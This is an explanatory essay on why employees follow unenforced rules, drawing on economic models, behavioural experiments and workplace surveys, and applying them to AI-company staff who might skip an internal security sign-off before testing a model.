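# Organisational norms, professional culture and rule compliance among AI developers

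## Rules, norms, duty and loyalty in organisations

People in organisations often follow rules that burden them and that nobody enforces. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have offered several explanations, many involving norms, which are shared standards of conduct that people expect each other to follow and approve of following. This matters for companies that develop advanced AI because much of their safety work consists of procedures that they wrote for themselves and that their own staff carry out, often with no outsider present.

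### A skipped sign-off

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has to start a test of a new model by the end of the day. Company rules require a colleague from the security team to check first that the model cannot reach the internet from the test machines, and to sign a form confirming this. The colleague has gone home. The engineer has run a dozen such tests without trouble, she is fairly sure the set-up is sound, and nobody reads the forms. If she starts without the signature, she will meet her deadline and almost certainly no one will find out.

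If the engineer waits until morning, she complies. Compliance means doing what a rule requires, whatever the motive, so she complies whether she fears for her job or thinks the check is worth having. The company can use that fear through incentive-based enforcement, which is the use of pay, promotion, fines, dismissal or other rewards and penalties to secure compliance. But a manager can only reward or punish what someone observes, and nobody is observing the engineer in this case.

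She might also wait because everyone on her team waits and would think less of a colleague who did not. She is then following a norm, but her compliance still depends on others seeing what she does. If she would wait even when no one would notice or punish a breach, she has internalised the norm. Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Altruism*, makes the same distinction, in which internal sanctions such as shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem help to enforce an internal norm, whereas material rewards and punishments come from outside. In his example, a person who has internalised truthfulness tells the truth even when it leaves her worse off.

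Duty is a felt obligation to do what a rule or role requires, regardless of the consequences. Loyalty is attachment to a group, leader, profession or mission that makes a person put its interests before their own. The two can easily lead to different decisions. An engineer who feels a duty to wait for sign-off will wait even if her whole team wants her to proceed. If she acts out of loyalty, her decision depends on what the people she is loyal to want. Loyalty often grows out of identification, in which a person sees themselves as a member of an organisation or profession and adopts its goals. An engineer may also be influenced by habits from earlier jobs. For example, if she once worked in a field where nobody approves their own work, she may still follow that rule. Professional culture consists of norms like this one, which belong to an occupation and which its members carry from one employer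 to another.

A junior employee who objects to what a colleague is about to do is speaking up, which means raising a concern with colleagues, managers or outsiders. If the company recognises the right of any ordinary employee to halt work that seems unsafe, the junior employee also has stop authority. Suppose the team starts one test without a signature, nothing goes wrong, and six months later nobody collects signatures at all. Sociologists call this normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because none has yet caused a disaster. A company's safety culture is its shared habits and priorities in dealing with hazards, as shown by what its people usually do.

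### Simon on authority, identification and docility

Herbert Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, asked why employees so often work hard when their employer sees only part of what they do. Economists of his day explained organisations through conflicts of interest between employer and employee, unequal information, the costs of making and policing contracts, and opportunism. Simon called such explanations "seriously incomplete" because they leave out authority, identification and coordination. The economist Suresh Naidu, in *What Simon Says*, an introduction to the article, writes that Simon was arguing against theories in which firms exist because they are the most efficient way to monitor a team or reduce transaction costs. Simon thought that competition pushes firms only weakly towards efficiency, which leaves room for habits, loyalties and orders to shape what they do.

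Authority explains some compliance. Most employees do not much mind which of several tasks they do first, and within that range they do what the manager asks. Ramalingam and Rauh call this range a zone of indifference or acceptance in *The Firm as a Socialization Device*, which presents a formal model that builds on Simon, among others. The engineer's decision falls outside that zone, since waiting means missing her deadline and no manager is there to give the order. Identification with the company can still influence her. If she has taken on the company's goals as her own, she treats a leak from the test machines as her loss too, and she may wait for that reason.

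Docility is the least familiar of Simon's ideas, and the word is misleading. A few months before the 1991 article, Simon used it in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* in its dictionary sense of "disposed to be taught". Docile people readily accept instruction, advice and commands. They do so without checking each item, because checking is mostly impossible. For example, most people avoid hot stoves without having touched one, and few people who avoid cholesterol have reviewed the medical evidence.

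Simon wanted to show that such readiness could survive natural selection even when it leads people to make sacrifices. Let *d* be the average number of extra offspring a docile person has because of the useful things she learns from others. Let *c* be the number she loses because society has also taught her to benefit others at her own expense. Docile and selfish people both benefit from the altruism of others, so those benefits cancel out and the docile person's advantage is *d* − *c*. As long as the sacrifices she is taught to make are not too large, *d* exceeds *c* and docile people have more offspring than selfish people. Docile people cannot keep the useful lessons and drop the harmful ones because, with limited time and knowledge, they cannot reliably tell them apart. Guilt then sustains the behaviour, and Simon stressed that it can operate whether or not anyone detects the breach.

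The argument concerns genes and whole societies, so it applies to a company only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. Ramalingam and Rauh quote a related point about employment from the 1991 article, that docile individuals "may do better at earning a living". A newcomer to an AI company absorbs hundreds of practices in the first months, most of which make her better at the job. She learns the sign-off rule along with them, and follows it partly because she has never asked whether that particular rule benefits her.

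Simon conceded that the mechanism would work less well if people could tell perfectly which lessons were for their own good and which were for the good of others. AI engineers are clever people under time pressure, and they can easily see that filling in a form nobody reads does them no good. Docility also transmits whatever the organisation teaches in practice, which may differ from its handbook. If a docile recruit's new team skips the signature, she will learn to skip it just as readily. The review article *Simon’s Selection Theory* focuses on a related assumption, that social organisations know better than individuals. That is a large assumption to make about a young company that handles a hazard few people understand.

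Gintis, who built a mathematical model of Simon's idea, acknowledged a more general and long-standing criticism that sociologists have an "oversocialised" picture of people, in which everyone blindly follows whatever their upbringing has taught them. People at least sometimes treat compliance as a strategic choice, so any useful account of rule-following must include self-interested calculation as well as moral commitment.

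### Identity as a cost of breaking the rule

Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, start from the United States Military Academy at West Point. On their first day, new cadets have their hair cut off, give up their clothes, and repeat a salute until they get it exactly right. The Army is trying to change what cadets want, so that they will feel bad about themselves if they fall short of what an officer should be. Standard economics cannot account for this change because it treats a person's preferences as fixed.

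The model turns that feeling into a term in an equation. A worker's utility, the economist's measure of how well off she is by her own lights, is

U = ln *y* − *e* + *I* − *t* × |*e*\* − *e*|

Here *y* is her income and *e* her effort. In the first two terms, she gains utility from income (a little less from each extra dollar) and loses it from effort. A standard model would include only these two terms. *I* is the utility she gets from belonging to a social category such as "officer" or "member of this firm". In the last term, *e*\* is the ideal effort for someone in her category. She loses utility in proportion to the gap between her effort and that ideal, and *t* is the rate of loss.

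Akerlof and Kranton compare two kinds of worker. An insider identifies with the firm, and her ideal is high effort. An outsider's ideal is to do as little as possible. To get high effort from the insider, the firm needs only a small gap between the wages it pays when things go well and when they go badly. The outsider needs a bigger gap, because working hard for the firm goes against his ideal and the firm must compensate him for that. Their example of an outsider is Mike, a steelworker whom Studs Terkel interviewed for his book *Working*. Mike did the job because he needed the money, put an occasional dent in the steel, and got into bar fights after work because he could not swear at his foreman.

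For the question of rules, a simpler version will do. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a breach, *F* the penalty if they do, *G* what the person gains by the breach, and *D* the inner cost of committing it, in money terms: the smallest sum that would make up for the guilt. She complies if

*pF* + *D* > *G*

In a hypothetical example, the engineer has a 2 per cent chance of getting caught (*p* = 0.02), getting caught would cost her $50,000 in lost bonus and prospects, and meeting the deadline is worth $5,000 to her. The expected penalty is 0.02 × 50,000 = $1,000, which is $4,000 less than the deadline is worth, so she waits for the signature only if her inner cost, *D*, exceeds $4,000. If *D* were zero, the company would have to raise the penalty above $250,000, or catch more than one breach in ten, to make her wait.

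The inequality treats her as indifferent to risk, but a cautious person would give a small chance of a large loss more weight than its expected value. It also uses the true value of *p*, whereas she will act on her guess. It still helps to place the terms defined earlier. The contempt of colleagues who find out belongs with the penalty *F*, since it depends on detection, and only the internalised part of the norm belongs in *D*. A motive can also move between the two terms. Akerlof and Kranton cite *The American Soldier*, a study of combat troops in the Second World War, in which recruits at first showed courage to escape the ridicule of the men around them and later held themselves to the same standard out of conscience.

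*D* can also be negative. An engineer who sees herself as an outsider, in a group that thinks safety forms are for the timid, feels worse for filling one in. If that feeling is equivalent to losing $1,000, she complies only when the expected penalty exceeds $6,000. With a 2 per cent chance of detection, the penalty itself would have to be more than $300,000.

### Why a company cannot simply watch and pay more

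Closer supervision can raise a low *p*, but it may also weaken workers' own motive to comply. In a second version of their model, Akerlof and Kranton let the firm choose between a strict supervisor, who reports on the workers, and a loose one, who does not. Under strict supervision the firm learns more, but the workers come to see the supervisor as one of "them" and turn into outsiders. Under loose supervision they identify with their workgroup, whose standard is lower than the firm would like, though perhaps higher than an outsider's. In the illustration, suppose that *D* starts at $4,500, so that the engineer complies by a margin of $500. The company raises detection from 2 to 5 per cent, which lifts the expected penalty to $2,500. If resentment at the monitoring cuts *D* to $2,000, the total falls from $5,500 to $4,500 and she stops complying. When a reward or penalty weakens an internal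 motive, economists call it crowding out. The model shows only that this could happen; evidence is needed to establish whether it does, and how strongly.

Good conduct is also difficult to reward with pay, because it is hard to measure. Ramalingam and Rauh use a standard model in which an employee has two tasks, one easy to measure (production) and one hard to measure (looking after the employer's equipment or brand). If the firm pays a bonus for production, the employee neglects the other task altogether, so the firm cannot safely pay a bonus for either. An AI company faces a similar problem because it can easily tell whether it released a model on time but can hardly tell whether the tests before launch were careful.

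The firm must then rely on what employees will do without a bonus, which Ramalingam and Rauh attribute to guilt. The employer sets a standard of effort *v*, and the employee chooses the degree λ to which she internalises it. Her disutility from effort *x* is ½*x*², and her guilt is ½λ(*v* − *x*)². She minimises the sum by choosing *x* = λ*v*/(1 + λ). Without a bonus, she therefore makes no effort at λ = 0, meets half the standard at λ = 1, and meets four-fifths of it at λ = 4. In the model, employees inside firms internalise the standard partly but never completely, which reduces the firm's problem but does not eliminate it. When performance is easy to measure and depends little on luck, incentives work better, and people in the model deal with each other as independent contractors.

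Akerlof and Kranton similarly argue that a firm gains most from investing in identity when effort is hard to observe, when much depends on effort at peak moments, and when identity is easy to instil. Armies meet all of these conditions. Recruits select themselves, live apart from civilians and find it hard to quit. AI companies meet some of them. Careful testing is hard to observe and matters most just before a launch, and many applicants presumably arrive already believing in the work. But engineers go home at night, and a skilled one can find another job, so any attachment to the company has to compete with others, and the company may lose the benefit of it when the engineer leaves. Even at West Point, identity is not enough on its own. The academy harshly punishes cadets who fall short, which Akerlof and Kranton read as a way to stop a minority of mavericks from influencing others.

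### Loyal to whom?

In the cases discussed so far, an engineer who identifies with something larger than herself feels bad about breaking the rules, but whether she does depends on what she identifies with.

Loyalty to a leader can lead an engineer to follow a rule or to break it, depending on what the leader is paying attention to at the time. If the head of the laboratory asks every week whether any test ran without a signature, a loyal engineer waits for the signature before starting a test. If the same person stops at her desk at six o'clock and asks when the results are coming, she starts the test without it, and may feel good about doing so. Her loyalty is equally strong in both cases, and it may end when the leader leaves.

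An engineer loyal to the firm will think about how a breach could harm it. She has a reason to wait, because an escaped model would cause a scandal, but also a reason to start, because a rival's launch next week would hurt the firm too. After a breach, the same loyalty may lead her to keep quiet to protect the company. In large organisations, much of this loyalty goes to the immediate team, whose standards can be looser than the firm's.

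Professional loyalty looks more promising as a reason to wait for the sign-off, at least among people trained in security or safety engineering, where independent checking is part of doing the job properly. An engineer with that training would be ashamed for former colleagues at other companies to know she had skipped it, and a new employer cannot easily talk her out of that feeling. A machine-learning researcher may come from a profession where people admire fast results and see forms as an insult to their expertise, in which case professional pride would make her less willing to wait.

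An engineer may also be loyal to the public mission. If she joined to keep AI from harming people, she has an excellent reason to wait for the check. But if she believes that her company has to stay ahead because less careful competitors would do worse, she will start to see each lost evening as a setback to the mission and the form as an obstacle to safety. This is probably the hardest case for the company, because she can skip the signature with a clear conscience (*D* is close to zero or negative) and still truthfully describe herself as deeply committed to safety.

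A company that wants staff to follow its sign-off rule therefore learns little from finding that they are loyal. It needs to know who or what they are loyal to, and what they think that loyalty requires of them when the rule applies.

### The rules that AI developers face

The sign-off is an internal approval, the lowest and most numerous kind of rule. Frontier safety policies rank above it. These are the published rules by which an AI company tests and safeguards its most capable models. Companies also make voluntary pledges, alone, together or to governments. Laws apply too, though until recently they covered little of this. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research organisation METR, sets out how far the law had developed by January 2026.

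| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What a breach can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Internal approval | The company | Discipline for the employee, if the company chooses |
| Frontier safety policy | The company | In California, a fine on a large developer of up to $1 million per violation |
| Voluntary pledge | The company, alone or with others | Lost reputation; no fine for the broken pledge as such |
| Law | Legislatures and regulators | Fines and other official action, on the company |

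The second row is surprising because a company that breaks its own rules also breaks the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A developer is "large" if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or is training, at least one model with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. These frameworks began as companies' own promises, and breaking one now carries a modest penalty. A $1 million penalty would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company in this tier.

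The European Union instead lets companies choose whether to sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means. According to Kodama and Chen, the European Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles the Californian law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

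These penalties fall on the company. The *F* in the engineer's calculation is whatever her employer would do to her, so a state fine affects it only if the employer passes the pressure down. The laws do reach individual employees through provisions on speaking up. Under SB 53, large developers must give staff who work on risk an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and no employer may retaliate against a California-based employee who reports a breach of the company's published safety policy to the authorities. Signatories of the European code commit to letting staff challenge decisions about risk and to giving risk managers incentives to estimate risk correctly. Although lawmakers cannot order anyone to hold a norm of candour, they have begun to ask for some of the conditions in which one could grow.

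### Three problems of measurement

Anyone who wants to know how much norms contribute has to estimate *D*, and nobody can observe it directly.

Workplaces always have some incentives. If skipping the sign-off were worth only $800 to the engineer, the expected penalty of $1,000 would be enough to make her wait, even if she felt no duty to do so. An observer could not tell from her waiting whether she was motivated by duty or the penalty. The same difficulty arises for groups. Akerlof and Kranton acknowledge that loyalty to a workgroup produces the same visible behaviour as a long-running bargain in which people cooperate today because others will repay or punish them later. They prefer the identity explanation because of what workers told the sociologists who studied them. Experimenters can separate these motives better by setting the penalty to zero and making sure everyone knows it, but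 they are then no longer observing people in a real workplace.

The values of a firm's staff also depend on who applies and whom the firm hires. Akerlof and Kranton tabulated a 1991 module of the General Social Survey, a national US survey, and found that 82 per cent of employees disagreed that they had little loyalty to their organisation, while 78 per cent said that their values and the organisation's were similar. The two economists point out that firms may have instilled those values, that workers may have chosen employers who already shared them, or that workers may have adjusted their values afterwards to feel better about their jobs. Similarly, an AI company with careful staff may have made them careful or merely hired careful people. The difference matters when the company doubles in size and has to recruit from a wider pool, or when staff leave.

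Finally, people misreport their own compliance. An employee who admits to skipping a check risks a penalty, and one who believes in the check also has to admit to something shameful. A stronger norm therefore gives people more reason to hide breaches, so surveys can overstate compliance most where the norm appears to work best. Company records do not rely on self-reports, but they include only the breaches the company detects. If it detects 2 per cent, a hundred skipped sign-offs leave about two entries in the log. If a new norm halved the breaches, the log would show about one entry, too small a change to distinguish from chance. If the company also doubled its detection rate, the log would still show about two.

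## Experiments and surveys on following rules without penalties

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by removing the penalty, making sure participants know this, and recording what they do instead of asking them. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments of this kind with 14,034 participants, most of them Americans doing small paid jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk.

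### The traffic-light task

The participant sees a circle, a red traffic light and a finishing line on her screen. She starts with 20 money units, worth $1 in total, and loses one unit every second until the circle crosses the line. She clicks once to move the circle to the light, where it stops, and can click again at any time to move it on to the finishing line. She reads in the instructions that she will earn most by finishing as fast as possible, and that "the rule is to wait until the traffic light turns green." The light changes after 12 seconds. If she doesn't wait, she faces no penalty and harms nobody, and the researchers cannot identify her.

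According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, people who waited typically earned $0.35 and people who did not earned $0.85. In the inequality *pF* + *D* > *G*, the gain from breaking the rule, *G*, is therefore 50 cents, and the expected penalty, *pF*, is zero because there was no penalty. A participant who understands the task will wait only if her aversion to breaking the rule, *D*, outweighs the 50 cents.

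Depending on the set-up, between 55 and 70 per cent of participants waited. The rate was 70 per cent among people who went straight from the instructions to the task, and 58 per cent among those who first answered two questions about what they would earn by waiting and by not waiting. Some of the first group may have missed that breaking the rule paid. Gächter and colleagues also suggest that many people follow rules by default, and that this tendency weakens once they think about what they would lose. An engineer with a deadline has already thought about what she would lose by following a rule, so the 58 per cent figure is the better guide to her behaviour.

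A red light might make people wait out of habit, so the researchers designed a version without one, in which the rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared. About 60 per cent complied. The rate was also 60 per cent among 103 students in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham, which suggests that online workers were not waiting merely for fear of losing their pay. Other researchers have used a task in which the rule is to put balls into the bucket that pays less, and found average compliance of 56 per cent across five countries. When people did that task twice, a month apart, the rates were 61 and 62 per cent, and individuals tended to behave the same way both times.

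The researchers got a very different result in 2021, when they reran the task with 381 Mechanical Turk workers and only 25 per cent complied. They discount this result because 60 per cent of the participants had internet addresses that suggested they were disguising their location, and 40 per cent said they had done a similar task before. But even the newcomers complied only 32 per cent of the time, and just 40 newcomers with unsuspicious addresses had done the traffic-light version, too few to show whether bad data explains the low rate. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, again found rates above 50 per cent in 2023, among 7,033 workers on a different platform, which makes bad data the likelier explanation.

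Age, sex and the five broad personality traits that psychologists usually measure made almost no difference to whether participants waited, so a company could not easily use a personality test to hire rule-followers. Patient people and people prone to shame were more likely to comply. The link with shame fits the idea that internal sanctions support the norm. The link with patience is harder to interpret, because the task may partly measure how much people mind waiting. However, Bicchieri and her co-authors found similar compliance in a task with no waiting. Following the sign-off rule also involves waiting, so patience could affect compliance there too.

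### Respect for the rule and expectations about others

People who act alone may still have beliefs about what others do and what others would think of them. To measure such beliefs, Gächter and colleagues described the task to a separate group of spectators and paid them for accurate guesses about other people. About 90 per cent of spectators thought that most people would find it socially inappropriate to break the rule. Their median guess was that 60 per cent of participants had followed it, which was close to the actual share. A pointless rule, stated once by a stranger, was enough to create a shared belief that people should follow it and that most do.

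To find out whether such beliefs affect behaviour, the researchers asked other participants what they would do in five situations, in which the share of people following the rule ranged from 0–20 per cent to 81–100 per cent. Participants' pay depended on their answer for the situation that matched what earlier participants had done. The share who said they would wait rose from 28.5 per cent when hardly anyone else complied to 56 per cent when nearly everyone did. Compliance also rose, from 35 to 56 per cent, as the share of people who would disapprove of a breach increased.

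These averages combine several types of people. Using these answers and those from a later experiment, Gächter and his co-authors estimate that about 23 per cent of people follow the rule whatever others do or think, and about 30 per cent follow it once enough others do. The rest always break it or give answers with no clear pattern. The researchers treat the 23 per cent as a lower bound on the share of people who respect the rule for its own sake.

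Conditional followers complicate the idea of an internalised norm. They wait even when nobody can see them, but how much breaking the rule would bother them (*D*) depends on what they believe about other people. Such an engineer, alone in the office, will wait for the signature as long as she thinks her colleagues would do the same. A rumour that they don't wait could change her mind, even though the penalty and the chance of getting caught haven't changed.

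### Adding a victim and a penalty

In their fourth set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues added other reasons to comply, one at a time. First they set aside a $1 donation to the Red Cross, which a participant would cancel by breaking the rule. Then they kept the donation and added a computer check with a known probability of catching rule-breakers, who lost everything they had earned in the task if caught. About 500 people took part in each condition.

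| Condition | Expected loss to a rule-breaker | Share who waited |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | None | 55% |
| Breaking the rule cancels a $1 donation | None | 61% |
| Donation, plus a 10% chance of detection | About 9 cents | 62% |
| Donation, plus a 90% chance of detection | About 77 cents | 78% |

Harm to others added about 7 percentage points to compliance, the weak penalty added almost nothing, and the strong penalty added 16 points. The weak penalty did little because 10 per cent of $0.85 is 8.5 cents, far below the 50 cents a participant gained by breaking the rule. It could only have changed the behaviour of people whose reluctance to break the rule was equivalent to just under 50 cents, and there were apparently few of them. The penalty may also have deterred some people from breaking the rule and made others less willing to comply, so that the two effects cancelled out.

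With a 90 per cent chance of detection, a risk-neutral participant who cared only about money would have waited, yet 22 per cent broke the rule. The researchers suggest that some were gambling on getting away with it, and that others expected most people to break the rule and wanted to do the same. About 6 per cent said they would break it whatever anyone else did, perhaps out of defiance.

Gächter and his co-authors point out that the penalty changed behaviour less than social expectations did, since moving from the lowest to the highest level of compliance by others added 20 to 25 points. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because 62 per cent of people were already complying when the researchers added the strong penalty. It could affect only the other 38 per cent, and about two in five of them began to comply. The comparison also depends on how large a penalty the researchers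 chose. The experiment does show that a rule can get more than half of people to comply before anyone enforces it, and that a penalty too small to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule adds little. The penalty in the engineer's case was also too small to outweigh the gain.

### What people do when they see a breach

In real workplaces, people often see what their colleagues do rather than having to guess. Gächter and colleagues tested the effect of this by having participants do the traffic-light task three times. In the second round, most participants saw one to six other circles on the screen, which replayed the moves of real earlier participants. The researchers varied how many of these peers waited.

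Among participants who saw no peers, 77 per cent waited at the red light in the second round. The rate was barely higher when all the peers waited. It fell by about 8 points when a single peer in a group of two or more went through the light, and to 55 per cent when all six did. Part of the effect remained in the third round, when participants were alone again. Those whose peers had all broken the rule were about 12 points more likely to break it than those whose peers had all waited. In a further test, people who saw others break the rule still thought following it was appropriate, but thought breaking it was less inappropriate. This resembles the first step in the normalisation of deviance, though it took minutes instead of months and nobody had to argue for the change.

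In *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation*, Engel (2021) reached a partly different result. He offered 178 participants, mostly students, money for moving up to 48 sliders on a screen, but gave them an arbitrary rule not to move more than a certain number. The limit ranged from 5 to 41 sliders. Participants first decided alone, then joined groups of six and said what they would do for each possible number of rule-breakers among the other five.

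In Engel's experiment, each additional rule-breaker made a participant about 2 percentage points more likely to break the rule too. Compared with when they had decided alone, participants broke the rule less often if all five others complied, and no more often if all five broke it. Gächter and his co-authors found almost the reverse. One possible reason is that only about 44 per cent of decisions in Engel's first stage complied with the rule, which left more room for improvement than in the other experiment, where compliance was already at 77 per cent. Another is that Engel's participants answered questions about hypothetical peers, which may affect people less than watching someone go through a red light.

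The disagreement matters less for a company than it might seem, because engineers rarely work alone. A manager needs to know whether an engineer behaves better among colleagues who comply than among colleagues who do not, and both experiments suggest that she probably would. Engel also found that when four or five others broke the rule, participants who broke it went further beyond the limit. At an AI lab, the equivalent might be an engineer who used to skip only the signature and now skips the check on the network as well.

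Engel then asked 221 people about three everyday situations. Willingness to keep to the speed limit in a village fell by about 11 points if one other driver was speeding, and by another 8 if many were. People were somewhat readier to hide income from the tax authorities if many others did, although this difference could have been due to chance. Almost everyone said they would carry their rubbish out of a national park, however much other hikers had left. These are only statements about imagined situations, and people like to present themselves as tidy. The answers suggest that the example of others matters most where people are unsure about a rule. If so, a company would have less to fear from one visible breach of a rule that its engineers consider plainly right than from a breach of one they think of as paperwork.

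It might also matter who breaks the rule. Bicchieri and colleagues expected people to copy a member of their own group more readily than an outsider. They grouped participants by whether they saw the striped dress in a well-known photograph as blue and black or white and gold. Even this trivial division made people favour their own side when they shared out money. Each participant then watched seven others choose between two branches of a path, one that paid 50 cents and one that paid $1. The rule was to take the 50-cent branch.

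Compliance was 60.2 per cent when all seven peers followed the rule and 54.5 per cent when one of them broke it. One breach cut compliance by 8 points in groups made up entirely of the participant's own side, and by 5.6 points in groups made up entirely of the other side. The difference between these effects could be due to chance, and the experiment could not reliably have detected a difference of that size. The researchers point out that the rule had no moral content and did not mark anyone as a member of the group. People might react differently to an outsider's breach if following the rule helped set their own group apart, as it could at a company that prides itself on being more careful than its rivals.

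### Two surveys of employees

In work published in 2005, the psychologists Tom Tyler and Steven Blader compared two ways of getting employees to follow rules. Unlike the participants in these experiments, employees have a boss, a career and a reason to care about the organisation that makes the rules. The first approach, which Tyler and Blader called command and control, relies on surveillance, rewards and punishments. The second, self-regulation, relies on employees believing that the rule-makers are entitled to make the rules (legitimacy) and that the organisation's values match their own.

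Their first study used confidential questionnaires from 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank, as they explain in an article for NYU Stern, the business school where Blader taught. On average, the respondents had been with the firm for 13 years and earned $84,000. The second study covered many industries across the United States. According to *Employee Rule Adherence*, the Institute for Public Relations' summary of the research, it included 4,430 employees and 831 supervisors, who rated how well the employees followed rules.

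Employees reported how often they followed the rules, how often they did so when no one would know, and how often they broke them. Tyler and Blader called the second behaviour deference, and it comes close to what an internalised norm would produce. To measure the effect of command and control, they asked how much attention supervisors paid to rule-following and how much getting caught would hurt the employee. They also allowed for the possibility that a punishment matters only if it seems likely.

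In the bank, legitimacy and shared values (self-regulation) together predicted compliance, deference and rule-breaking better than surveillance and sanctions (command and control) did. In the national sample, the results from employees' own reports were more mixed. Legitimacy and shared values were again related to all three behaviours, and legitimacy seemed to matter somewhat more than shared values. But employees who thought their supervisors would notice a breach also followed the rules more and broke them less. Self-regulation had the stronger influence on deference and rule-breaking, and command and control had the stronger influence on ordinary compliance. Tyler and Blader concluded from the two studies together that command and control generally has the weaker effect.

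In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, Tyler (2005) cites an estimate from his earlier work with Blader that incentives account for only about 10 per cent of the variance in employees' behaviour, a measure of how much employees differ from one another.

### Procedural justice

Tyler argues that legitimacy comes from procedural justice, which is the fairness of the procedures by which an organisation makes and applies its decisions, as distinct from the fairness of the outcomes. An engineer may lose an argument about whether her model needs another week of testing and still think the decision was made fairly, because the people who made it listened to her, applied the same standard to other teams and gave their reasons. She may also think a decision in her favour was made unfairly if she got it because her manager is friends with the head of security.

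According to Tyler, fair procedures lead employees to identify with the organisation, see its rules as legitimate and think its values are close to their own. They then feel personally responsible for following the rules, so the organisation can spend less on watching them. He reports that procedural justice was the main influence on these beliefs in his research, though he acknowledges that other studies have not always supported the theory.

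If he is right, an AI company could improve compliance with its sign-off rule without adding a penalty. It could let engineers comment on the rule before it takes effect, explain what the check is for, and hold senior researchers to it as well. Including senior researchers may matter most. Exempting a star researcher is unfair to everyone else, and it is also a breach the whole team can see, so it would weaken compliance as happened in the peer experiments.

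### How far to trust the surveys

In the bank, and in part of the national study, each employee reported both her beliefs about the company and her own behaviour. Someone who feels good about her job may exaggerate both. Tyler and Blader collected the supervisors' ratings to correct for this, but supervisors cannot see what employees do when they are alone, which is the behaviour that matters most for the sign-off.

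The questions may favour self-regulation. Deference means following rules when no one will know, so the fear of detection can hardly influence it, which helps explain why surveillance did worse on this measure. One statement used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", and one question about compliance asked how often the employee followed the supervisor's policies. People who agree with the statement will tend to answer "very often" to the question, because both reflect nearly the same attitude.

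The direction of cause is also uncertain, as it was in Akerlof and Kranton's survey data. Employees who have broken the rules may decide afterwards that the rules were illegitimate. Or a good manager may produce both respect for the rules and compliance, by treating people fairly and organising the work so that the rules are easy to follow. Only an experiment that changed how fairly a company treated some of its staff, but not others, could separate these possibilities.

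The figure of 10 per cent has a further weakness, because a survey can show what distinguishes a firm's more compliant employees from its less compliant ones under the present system, but not what would happen without that system. If every employee in a division works under the same cameras and faces the same penalties, differences in enforcement explain none of the differences in behaviour, yet breaches might double if the firm took the cameras down.

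For the same reason, the surveys do not justify removing surveillance. The Institute for Public Relations says surveillance may undermine employees' own motives and advises managers to reduce or eliminate it, but testing that claim would require observing people before and after an organisation introduced or removed a penalty. The national survey suggests more caution, since employees who expected supervisors to notice breaches reported fewer of them.

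### Codes of ethics

Many companies and professions try to create norms by writing them down. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics that it updated in 2018 for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants read 11 short stories about ethical problems in software and said how they would respond. Telling some of them to consider the code when deciding had no observable effect on their answers. In a press release from the researchers' university, NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill said the profession now had to ask what could promote ethical behaviour instead.

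The result is discouraging but narrow. With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It tested the effect of reading the code once, whereas a profession hopes its members will absorb the code over years of training and work. Participants may also have known the respectable answer without reading the code.

One sentence about a traffic light got most people to give up money, while a code of ethics had no measurable effect, perhaps partly because the sentence specified exactly what to do. A code consists mostly of general principles, which developers who want to ship a product can interpret generously. If so, an AI company would benefit more from a rule specifying who must sign which form before a test than from a statement that its staff put safety first.

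The website It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), which reviews research on software development, pointed out that participants in the experiment who already knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample was very small, and people who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with. But the result fits the idea that people learn from vivid cases what their colleagues and the public will condemn.

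Whether a code of conduct works may depend on whether the company enforces it. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño's meta-analysis *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010) pooled research on the sources of unethical decisions at work. The abstract of *Good apples in good barrels*, a later article on how employees respond to codes, says meta-analytic evidence suggests that strong enforcement of a code reduces unethical behaviour, but cautions that few studies support this. The CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, advises companies that a code will do little unless they actively enforce it, and that they should enforce it consistently for all employees.

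This can be reconciled with the experiments, in which people followed a rule without any enforcement, because enforcement can do more than frighten people. When a company disciplines someone for skipping a check, it also shows everyone else that the rule is real and that most people are expected to keep it, which is what the conditional followers in the traffic-light task wanted to know. If so, failing to enforce a code may reduce compliance by more than the loss of deterrence alone would, because employees who see breaches ignored conclude that nobody takes the code seriously.

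Enforcement may also work best on the people who need it least. The subtitle of *Good apples in good barrels* reports that conscientious people are more responsive to code enforcement. In the Smith School of Business article *Building a pipeline of ethical leaders*, the researcher Maerz argues that employees regulate themselves better when they feel part of a system that values fairness than when they simply fear punishment. The same article describes ethical leadership as mainly helping people who are already inclined to be honest. If so, a company that relies on example and exhortation would still need another way to deal with the minority who respond to neither.

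For several factors, the meta-analysis *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* found a stronger link with what people did than with what they said they intended to do. The paper suggests that people sometimes act unethically on impulse, without weighing reasons as most theories assume. If that is right, asking developers how they would respond to a story, as McNamara and colleagues did, may miss influences that matter when a developer is tired and running late. It would also favour rules that do not rely on a person's judgement at the moment of temptation, such as one enforced by a test machine that will not start until a second person has approved the run.

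### Breaking rules for the organisation's sake

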